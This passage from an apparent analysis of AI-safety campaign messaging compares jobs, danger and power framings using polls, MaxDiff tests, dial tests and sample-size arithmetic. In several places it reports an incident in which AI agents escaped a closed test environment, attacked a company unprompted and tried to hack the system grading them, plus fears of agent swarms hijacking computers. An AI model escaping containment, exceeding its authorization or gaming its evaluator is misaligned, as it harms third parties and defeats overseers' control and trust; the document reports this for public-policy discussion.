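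Another reader, Henry Howard, thought the post was so self-assured that it seemed cultish. He also complained that it depended on too many other posts, and he could find only two messages he was supposed to spread. A defender replied with a list of five. Karnofsky pointed out that he had summarized the background in expandable boxes. Still, if a regular reader of such a forum could miss most of the messages, a newcomer would probably miss them too.

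Ardenlk warned that if a campaigner explains one way AI might become dangerous, people may think that fixing it solves the whole problem, so the campaigner should present it as one example among many. Karnofsky agreed. This advice matters more now that there are real incidents that companies can describe as fixed.

Peter Slattery doubted that the friend in the example was still typical. He wrote that everyone on LinkedIn had already seen many posts about ChatGPT, so a post about AI safety was unlikely to make anyone first notice AI's potential and decide to speed it up. Nearly four years later, this objection is much stronger. The public knows that AI is powerful, and very few of the people a campaign reaches could build an advanced model if they wanted to. But they can vote for politicians who promise to win the AI race. A power message is more likely to waste the audience's attention than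 to tell them something new, unless it strengthens the case those politicians are already making.

### Amodei, Trump and the same first step

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company and the president of the United States drew opposite conclusions from AI's power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. On its own, that claim could have been used to attract investors.

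Amodei used the Hugging Face incident to supply the missing step. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the whole internet by hijacking computers. He concluded that companies should increase AI's capabilities more slowly. He proposed that they let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states.

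Amodei also used AI's power to explain why slowing down had become worthwhile. He thought researchers could have learned little from the pause people proposed in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that mattered. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought newer models were capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways, so another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. A campaigner can use this point to answer anyone who says a slowdown would only delay the problem.

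Hours after the essay appeared, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. "Whoever wins AI wins," he replied, adding that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) also quotes him as saying "we could put guardrails", though he said critics were raising things that would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In posts quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he described a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

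Trump accepted that AI was powerful but denied that it was out of control. Telling him it was even more powerful than he thought would have given him another reason not to slow down. His administration had responded better to a specific danger a few months earlier. In June, The Straits Times reports, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

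The exchange illustrates the competing conclusions, but it doesn't show that power messages make people want to race. Trump had favoured light regulation of AI since returning to office in January 2025, long before Amodei's essay. Other politicians who heard the September warnings became more cautious. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* lists Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, among those calling for action. Senator Ted Cruz, who had previously argued that strict rules could cost America its lead, was discussing legislation on catastrophic risks.

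Some in China saw the essay as an attempt to hold the country back. The foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as a way to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These readers had some grounds for their view, because Amodei had promised in the essay that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead.

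Amodei still combines caution with competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he supports keeping export controls on China. It is consistent to want democracies to stay ahead and to go more slowly, but if Karnofsky is right that people remember the simpler idea, many readers will remember that China must not win.

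### Do voters want to win the race?

Most American voters appear to put AI regulation ahead of beating China, though the size of the majority is uncertain. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but Republican support was lower than among Democrats and independents.

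The phrase is Swartz's description of the choice. The article's text does not quote the question and reports the result only as a majority. The wording matters because "potentially ceding the lead" is a milder consequence than "letting China win". In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was leaving AI companies lightly regulated or adopting strict rules that could let a country such as China take the lead. Forty-three percent said light regulation was the bigger risk, short of a majority, and 33 percent said strict rules were.

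The race argument does persuade some people. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked respondents what AI policy they wanted, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still wanted limits. The poll seems to have had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may have come from being asked again.

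Voters' beliefs about which country is winning also matter. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, only 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Trump's argument for protecting a lead and the Change Research question both assume that people believe there is one. Respondents who thought China was already ahead may have felt they had nothing to lose from stricter rules.

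Arguments for winning through deregulation are not especially popular by themselves. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the country should do everything it could to help its companies win, including removing red tape; 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen said AI was possibly the best thing civilization had ever created and that developing it was a moral obligation; 32 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Politicians also defend those limits by pointing to China, but in the AI Policy Institute's June survey only 16 percent of likely voters would have barred states from regulating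 AI.

But voters do care about competition. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority supported both keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home. An advocate should probably tell such voters that a company that loses control of its model has not won anything, or that safety rules are compatible with a lead over China, rather than that the race is unimportant.

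It is harder to make the case for international rules. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May poll in which 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently.

These results suggest that Karnofsky was right to worry more about officials than about the public. But the pollsters did not first tell people how powerful AI was, so the surveys cannot show which way a power message would shift their views.

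### Does frightening talk sell AI?

Another objection to the power framing is that it advertises the companies' products. In an essay earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count. Quartz thought the essay also served to position the company. Such descriptions may frighten some readers but make investors want a share of the technology.

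The companies have plenty to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Business Day notes that each new capability can help justify more investment. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the sale. Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals.

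Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, rejected the charge in advance. Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, executives softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private. Having just resigned, Coxon had less reason to promote the company, though outsiders cannot check what its executives say in private. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would wait until the next year to sell shares while it focused on safety. That delay would be odd if the warnings were meant to raise the share price.

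Sincere warnings can still help sales, so proving the speakers honest doesn't fully answer the objection. The warnings could also be true even if the speakers are self-interested. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, knows of the suspicions about Amodei's essay but takes Amodei's worries at face value. He thinks people can discuss the proposal's flaws without rejecting its message.

A better reply is that the objection applies to only part of the argument. A company would print "our model can do a week of an accountant's work" in a sales brochure, but not "our agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack". Sacks himself pointed out that AI companies face enormous legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a selfish motive for slowing down, but it is also a reason to doubt that stories of lost control are good for business.

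Campaigners outside the industry can therefore avoid most of the problem by describing what AI companies have failed to control and mentioning capability only as much as the story requires. They also don't need to repeat a company's forecast about its next model, which is the claim most likely to be advertising.

### When "power" means who controls AI

"A few billionaires will control this" is a claim about people, although it sounds like the power framing. People who make it blame company owners and their political allies, and the remedies they usually propose are to tax them, break up their companies or put their decisions under public control. The complaint is more serious if AI is perfectly obedient, because its owners could then use it without depending on employees who might refuse an order. A technical solution to the control problem would therefore satisfy someone who fears rogue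 AI, but it could also increase the owners' power.

Alex McCoy, the Humans First organizer, thinks the two fears have the same source. He sees job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power in their companies. Transformer makes a similar connection and describes Bernie Sanders, whose politics centres on resisting billionaires, as the first prominent politician to take up the safety movement's cause. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, months before the summer's incidents. The connection is real but limited. A few executives do decide how much risk everybody else will bear, but making them accountable would not by itself solve the problem of how to control the systems.

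#### Whom it attracts, and whom it may repel

The message appeals to some conservatives as well as to the left. Toscano and Stone tested several anonymous statements, including one by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said that AI was working against the working man and helping to "install a rich and powerful elite". Forty-four percent of voters agreed with it. Only a statement by Pope Leo XIV, who called on AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, did better, with 60 percent agreement. Hawley's statement was also about workers, so the result doesn't show how much of its appeal came from the mention of an elite.

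Attacking the rich probably appeals less to Republican voters than to Democrats. In Blue Rose Research's polling, 88 percent of Harris voters but only 41 percent of Trump voters said things in America are rigged for the elite. A campaigner speaking to conservatives might do better to say "unaccountable companies" than "billionaires". In Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment, Trump voters responded well to Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, which suggests that many of them are willing to punish the companies.

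The message may also repel allies inside the industry. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all supported slowing down in September, and all three are obvious targets for a campaign against AI billionaires. An advocate who cites their warnings as expert testimony while calling them power-hungry would need to explain why someone dangerous might also be right. Anton Leicht believes that AI safety's strongest assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run populist movement could ruin both.

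Anger at named individuals can also become ugly. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, some people celebrated on social media. The man police arrested had written about existential risk, not billionaires, so there is no reason to blame the concentration message for the attack. Still, a campaign that casts named people as villains has a particular duty to condemn violence and offer people lawful ways to act.

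#### Which safety measures it supports

Concentration of power is a strong argument for independent testing and incident reporting. If a handful of executives decide in private whether their own product is safe, an outside examiner takes away some of that power, and a duty to report accidents makes them harder to hide. The same argument supports Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies, provided the evaluators do not depend on the companies' goodwill.

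The power framing supports requiring a means of shutdown less clearly, because someone has to control it. In September Trump boasted that his administration already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. A voter who distrusts him may not want to give him more, even to stop a rogue system.

A pause would stop the leading companies from extending their power, but it could preserve their lead over smaller competitors, especially if the rules were expensive to follow. Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress could look like a cartel to the same audience. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

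Publishing the best AI models so that everyone can use them is a popular remedy for concentration, but it could increase the danger. It would weaken the hold on AI of the few companies that own those models, but it would also give the models to people who want to misuse them, and no one could recall the copies.

Warnings about concentrated power can also encourage the race to build AI. When Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, he too is warning about who will control it. A listener who worries mainly about the wrong people owning AI may decide that better people should build it as fast as they can. To avoid this, a campaigner has to argue that nobody should have such power without outside checks, whether the owner is a billionaire, the Chinese government or a company with good intentions.

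## Testing the framings against each other

Researchers have mostly tested the jobs and danger framings in separate experiments, with different questions and in different years, and they have hardly tested the power framing. Advocates can't tell from these results which framing works best, because a seven-point rise on one question may be easier to achieve than a three-point rise on another. A fair comparison would test all three framings on similar people under the same conditions.

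### What the methods measure

Campaigns and researchers mainly use three methods to compare messages. They are easy to confuse, because each of them produces a "winning" message.

| Method | What people do | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff | Repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set | Which message do people prefer to the others? | Whether any of the messages changes anything |
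| Survey experiment | Read one randomly chosen message, or none, then answer questions | How much does the message change beliefs, support or action? | Which part of the message made the difference |
| Dial test | Turn a dial up or down while listening | At which moments do listeners warm to the message or turn against it? | Whether the wider public would react the same way |

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, asks people to pick the most and least compelling messages from each set they see. This avoids two problems with ratings. If a pollster asks people to rate 18 messages out of ten, many will give nearly everything an eight, and some people will rate more generously than others. The simplest way to score a message in MaxDiff is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number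 of times they saw it. A message that appeared 3,000 times and got 1,000 "most" votes and 500 "least" votes would score +0.17.

Every question produces one "most" vote and one "least" vote, which cancel out, so the average score is always zero if all the messages appear equally often. Unless they all tie, some will score below zero even if every message is good.

In a survey experiment, researchers assign messages to participants at random, so the groups should be alike in everything except the message they read. Without a control group, Menon and Zhang could have compared the dates in the study of job forecasts that UC Merced publicized, but they could not have known whether any of the forecasts raised concern. The main weakness of survey experiments is that participants pay more attention than they would at home. In one set of experiments on AI messages, the researchers kept each message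 on the screen for at least 30 seconds, far longer than most people spend on a post they scroll past.

A dial test is more useful for editing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions the firm held in July and August on AI risk messages with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. A campaigner watching the dials might learn that an audience liked a speech until the speaker said "extinction". But dial-test groups are small, and people can enjoy a speech without changing their minds.

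A campaign with enough money could cut a long list of messages with MaxDiff, improve the best ones with dial tests, and then run a survey experiment to find out whether they work.

### Jobs first and extinction last

The best-known comparison of AI messages is the MaxDiff test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random from a list of 18. The list had three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as possible. They recruited people through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education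 and 2024 presidential vote.

Jobs messages had the highest average score, and messages about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so a campaigner who chooses that theme can worry less about exact wording.

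Chance probably does not explain this order. The 1,063 respondents saw 63,780 messages in total (1,063 × 15 × 4), or about 3,540 showings of each of the 18 messages. If people picked a message as most compelling a quarter of the time and as least compelling a quarter of the time, its margin of error would be about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. The true margin is larger, perhaps almost twice as large, because each person saw the same message three or four times and probably reacted similarly each time. That is still precise enough to separate a strong message from a weak one.

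#### Exceptions by age and politics

The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The sample probably included only about a hundred people that young, so their ranking could easily differ in another survey.

Older people, particularly those over 65 with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. This fits the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a warning about jobs made people over 65 more willing to sign. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and people aged 35 to 44 were more receptive than others to messages about mental health. Messages about children especially appealed to women, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Messages about weapons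 of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

That last result applies to the danger framing too, because a warning that AI could help someone build a weapon is a danger message. The test ranked extinction last, not danger as a whole. A campaigner speaking to older conservatives could take the result as a reason to lead with the danger of people using AI to build weapons.

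#### Caring about jobs and acting on it

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the greatest potential to mobilize people. Their own focus groups give some reason to doubt this about jobs, because participants cared deeply about work but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A bookkeeper who thinks this way might pick the jobs message in every question but respond to it by retraining rather than by taking political action.

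When the same focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine. People could blame a company for those deaths, and parents would not blame the child the way someone might blame a laid-off worker for not retraining.

### Why last place does not mean no effect

Suppose six messages raise support for a testing law by 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 points. A MaxDiff test would still rank one of them last, even though all six are very good. If none of the six changed anyone's mind, the test would still rank one first. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so their results are consistent with either case.

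People may also find a message compelling because they already agree with it. A truck driver might pick the jobs message because they fear self-driving trucks, even though it would do little to change their views. An unfamiliar claim could lose every comparison and still teach people something. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised people's estimates of what AI could do, although existential risk came last in the MaxDiff test.

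It is also unclear what people were judging. The paper says in one place that they chose the most compelling message, and in another that they chose the message most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Even if all the respondents had action in mind, they were predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. In the petition experiment, few of those who said they would sign did so. The question did not mention any particular safety measure, so the ranking cannot show which theme would win support for testing, incident reporting or a pause.

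With only three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. This seems to have happened to mental health, where people strongly disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The other two messages averaged zero, and without that one, mental health would probably have ranked above both inequality and existential risk. Existential risk might also have done better with better-written messages. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the rhetorical tactic, since jobs and children did well however they were presented. That is some reassurance, but they acknowledge that they could test only a tiny fraction of the possible messages.

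The list had no power theme. Inequality was the closest, but a complaint that AI makes the rich richer is about who benefits from AI, not how capable it is, so the test doesn't show whether "AI is so powerful that it should frighten you" would have ranked above jobs or below extinction.

The date also matters because respondents answered nine months before the Hugging Face break-in. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that security worries at the time raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction.

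### A trial that included a real petition

The closest thing to a direct experimental comparison appears to be a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 adults read about AI harms in this preregistered, randomized study in March 2026. The researchers then measured the participants' willingness to act and scored each harm on an index.

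| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last again, and the result is more convincing because this test used a different method in a different country. But jobs did much worse than in the American test, perhaps partly because environmental harm was not among the six American themes. A message can win a MaxDiff test because a stronger one was left out, and jobs might have come second in October 2025 if the list had included data centres.

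By the end of the trial, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of mobilization than a statement of intent, but the figure covers the whole sample, so it does not show which harm persuaded people to sign. It is also not comparable with the far lower share who signed in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, because petitions differ in what they ask for and how easy they are to sign.

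Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on current harms and on harms to others, especially others they felt responsible for. This could explain why jobs scored only 58, if people think of job loss as a future harm to themselves. But angry people may differ from calm people in other ways, so the link between anger and action does not prove that making someone angry will make them act. The trial also predates the summer's incidents, which may provoke more anger than a forecast of extinction.

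The founder who wrote the post sees the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is not a fair test of the messages, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The people in Pennsylvania also had a particular decision to oppose and local officials who could stop it, and campaigners against extinction can rarely offer supporters either.

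### When a calmer audience counts as success

Which message wins can depend on the outcome researchers choose to measure. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wanted people to understand how AI can reproduce society's biases and harm poor and minority communities. In the research behind its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), calming people's fear of AI counted in a message's favour. An advocate who wants people to fear a loss of control could count the same result as a failure.

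The research involved 8,255 Americans, 7,867 of them in three rounds of survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest took part in interviews, small group discussions and a pilot survey. In the experiments, the researchers tested 32 messages against control groups who read none. The messages included definitions of AI, metaphors, appeals to fairness, rights or justice, and accounts of a system rigged by corporations or the wealthy. None was a jobs, danger or power framing.

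The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious as humans are. It also recommends explaining that people are involved at every stage, that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases in its data, and that powerful companies control it. It advises advocates to appeal to justice and to illustrate the harm with real cases, such as police software that sends more patrols to already over-policed neighbourhoods.

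The effects were modest. When a message said that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group. A version that mentioned society's biases but not power raised it by 1.75 percent, which was not statistically significant. Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 4 percent with the "amplify" metaphor. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few effects of this size could appear by chance.

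The mention of power is interesting for campaigners who want to talk about its concentration, but the experiment does not show that mentioning power raises support for restraining AI companies. The FrameWorks Institute's surveys included questions about policies such as independent audits and a federal AI department, and in earlier rounds about halting existing companies' AI work until somebody had assessed it. But the survey results the institute published in support of its recommendations are all about people's understanding of AI. Understanding may lead to support for regulation, but the published results do not show what wins that support.

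#### The effect on fear of a takeover

Before seeing the definition, some participants in the interviews and group discussions argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Hearing that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about it as a tool that humans control. The institute recommends the definition partly for this reason. It regards such fears as a misconception that distracts people from present injustice.

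That reassurance rests on a weak inference, because a system does not have to be conscious to act against its operators' wishes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious. Most of the research also took place before the public had heard of AI agents, so the same definition might be less calming today. Still, campaigners who use the danger framing can learn from the research that many people connect the threat with consciousness. If they do not explain that the two are separate, an opponent can dismiss the warning by saying that AI is only a computer program.

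The institute also found that people tend to see technology as neutral and blame harm on individual "bad actors" who use it, so they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A message about someone using AI to make a pathogen should therefore probably name whoever released the model without checking what it could do.

### How many people a comparison needs

Many of the tests people use to choose a message are too small for that purpose. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which short explanations of AI risk influenced concern and support for regulation among 100 participants. This is encouraging for a pilot, but a sample of that size cannot show which of several good messages is best.

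The standard way to plan a survey experiment is to decide on the smallest effect worth detecting and work out how many people it would take to detect it. If *p₁* is the share of the control group who support a measure and *p₂* is the share among people who read the message, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect that does not exist and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. These choices correspond to the figures 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

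If 60 percent of the control group support a law and the message raises this to 65 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275, or 0.4675. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,470 people per group. If the message raises support only to 63 percent, the same calculation gives about 4,130. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

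| What the researcher wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A message raises support from 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
| A message raises support from 60% to 63% | 4,130 |
| One framing produces 65% support and another 63% | 9,040 |
| A message raises petition signing from 3% to 4% | 5,300 |

The third row matters most for choosing between framings. Showing that a jobs message works is much easier than showing that it works better than a danger message, because two decent messages may differ by only a couple of points. If a smaller study finds "no significant difference" between them, they may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference.

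By this standard, a two-group experiment with 100 people could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 60 to 85 percent. A study that questions the same people before and after they read something can use fewer people, but participants can often guess what the researcher hopes to find. The FrameWorks Institute had about 225 people per message, enough to detect a rise from 60 to about 72 percent on a yes-or-no question. It mostly used averages of several questions, which can be more precise, so its experiments were more sensitive than that figure suggests. They were still better suited to testing whether a message had any effect than to ranking 32 messages.

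### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared all three framings with a control group and measured support for a named safety measure, a costly action and whether the effects lasted. Each feature exists somewhere. Battiston and colleagues had a control group, real petitions and a follow-up, but their statements were about automation and jobs. Social Change Lab compared jobs with extinction and included a petition, but apparently no message about capability alone. A better experiment could work as follows:

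1. Recruit about 16,500 adults and randomly assign them to four equal groups: jobs, danger, power and control.
2. Have each person in the first three groups read one of ten messages that use the assigned framing. People in the control group read something equally long about another subject.
3. Ask everyone to choose between a law requiring independent safety tests before release and a voluntary system run by the companies.
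4. Ask them to rank AI among other national issues, and to say whether their country should develop AI faster to stay ahead of its rivals.
5. Invite them to send an email to their own representative about the testing law, and count the emails they actually send.
6. Put the questions on the law and on national issues to them again six weeks later, without showing them the message a second time.

Using ten messages per framing would reduce the chance that a single sentence, like the one about the therapist, determines the result. The danger messages should cover misuse, loss of control and extinction, since people react to these differently. The power messages should be about capability alone, without the claim that nobody can control the system.

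Asking people to choose between a required and a voluntary system leaves more room for opinion to shift than asking about a measure that nearly everybody supports. The question about rivals is included because a power message might backfire, raising support for racing as well as for testing. If the survey asked only about testing, such a message would look like a success.

An email takes more effort than a click, and a legislator's office may notice it. But few participants would send one, so even 4,130 people per group might be too few to detect a difference between groups. Researchers could also measure an easier action, such as donating part of the survey payment to a group that campaigns for the law.

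The follow-up is the hardest part because people drop out. About a quarter of the respondents in Battiston and colleagues' study answered the follow-up. If the same share answered here, each group would have about 1,030 people left after six weeks, too few to detect even a five-point effect reliably. The researchers would have to pay people well to return or start with many more people. They should also publish in advance which result they will treat as the main one. Otherwise, with three framings, a control group and several outcomes, they could find a result to support almost any theory.

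An experiment like this is expensive but feasible. The FrameWorks Institute paid the 250 people in its pilot survey $2.50 each. At that rate, 16,500 participants would cost about $41,000. The survey company's fees, the follow-up and the researchers' time could multiply that total several times over. According to Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a page seeking funds for experimental message testing, the organization had raised about $240,000 in 12 months for all its work on AI safety, climate and animal rights. One such experiment could use up most of a budget that size, so a larger funder would probably have to pay for it.

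## Combining the framings, and getting from everyday harms to safety measures

A campaign can use more than one framing, and many already do. A speaker with five minutes can begin with jobs and end with rogue agents. Combining framings helps AI safety only if the first worry makes people more open to the next, and if the law they end up supporting addresses catastrophic risks.

### Do worries about AI compete?

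Learning about one way AI can go wrong usually makes the others more believable. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines do not displace everyday worries is consistent with this. People on every side of the AI debate nevertheless complain that concern about one harm distracts from another. Harms do sometimes compete for a legislature's time, but it is strange to assume that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among them.

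Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has publicly said that he was wrong. He also doubts that people working on catastrophic risk and people working on bias and fairness crowd each other out in policymaking. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the two groups have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

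The same voters often hold both kinds of worry. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, and about three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI. Given those shares, at least a third of these voters must hold both views. One of the survey's sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for AI regulation. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, described related focus groups to Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*. The researchers wanted to know whether people just disliked having a data centre nearby or had larger worries about AI. Thomas concluded that it was both, because people most opposed the data centres built for AI. These findings don't show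 that one worry causes the other.

Combining framings can also cause problems. If an advocate gives five reasons for a law, an opponent can attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Their remedies can conflict, as they do over whether to publish the best models. Some safety advocates complain that the word "safety" became unwelcome in the Trump administration because officials associated it with campaigns about bias.

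Campaigners with different worries may also be unequally able to help each other. A halt to development would delay some job losses as well as reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a campaigner who fears extinction has something to offer an accountant worried about losing work. A campaigner who cares only about chatbots that flatter teenagers has less to offer in return, because a company could fix the flattery and still build a far more capable model. A campaign that opens with jobs or children depends on everyday worries making people more likely to fear catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi tested the reverse effect, and there is less evidence for this one.

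### Present problems first, then a break-in

The dial tests that Engagious ran on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 are the closest thing to a trial of a combined message. The firm concluded that one sequence worked with both conservatives and liberals, men and women alike:

1. Present problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. A real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
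3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
4. Specific rules, which the government needs to impose because the companies are not taking safety seriously.

The sequence opens with the jobs framing and uses the danger framing to make the case, with a warning about concentration of power along the way. It does not use the power framing.

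The script ended with six rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres. Participants supported these rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But jobs come first in the script's list of present problems, and none of the rules would protect jobs. A truck driver who had agreed with the script up to that point might notice that it uses worry about jobs to win support for other measures.

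#### What changed between the rounds

The July script relied on the AI executives' warnings that left conservatives unconvinced, and it did not make catastrophe seem plausible. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment and attacked the company without human direction. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), independent investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

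Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants took the future problems seriously in August, after dismissing them as conjecture in July. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious had always planned to move from present concerns to catastrophe, but had not expected to need a real example in between.

The result is believable because people need less trust to accept a description of something that happened than an executive's prediction. But Engagious also made other changes to the script. It removed the executives, and a messenger whom conservatives distrust may actively weaken a message. It acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were already thinking it. Participants responded by bringing up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm also dropped the claim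 that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the script more convincing, and so could two or three weeks of news.

The groups were small, as they usually are in dial tests, and the published summary contains no scores. Engagious also doesn't describe a version that put the incident first and jobs second, so we can't tell from these tests whether the order mattered. Perhaps a campaigner could open with the break-in and do just as well. A survey experiment with the same paragraphs in different orders could settle this.

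The more useful results from the tests are people's comments on the rules. After hearing about the problems, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals supported the measures too, but some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Pollsters usually find this group wary of international rules, so the result is surprising and would be worth checking in a larger sample.

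### Can anger about chatbots produce safety rules?

The spillover argument is about how a campaign could move from everyday problems to rules for catastrophic risk. People in these sessions heard about the rules within minutes of hearing about the problems. In politics the two may be years apart, and legislators may lose interest in between.

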